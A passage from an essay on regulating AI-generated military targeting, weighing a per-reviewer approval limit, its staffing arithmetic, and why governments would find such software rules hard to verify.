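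Such a rule would also need to account for the number of targets. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, one reviewer can do 32 in an eight-hour shift, and a unit that wants to approve 1,000 newly generated targets in that time needs 32 reviewers. A limit on approvals per reviewer would make commanders choose between adding reviewers and striking fewer targets. They would object that an enemy may not observe the same limit, which is a valid objection for incoming missiles but a weaker one for a building that has stood in the same place for years.

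Any of these rules would be harder for outsiders to verify than a ban on a type of weapon, because software leaves no physical evidence and an army can rename a targeting program an analysis tool. Governments would mostly have to rely on their own inspectors, auditors and parliaments, who have the authority to request the logs but often lack the clearance or technical staff to read them.
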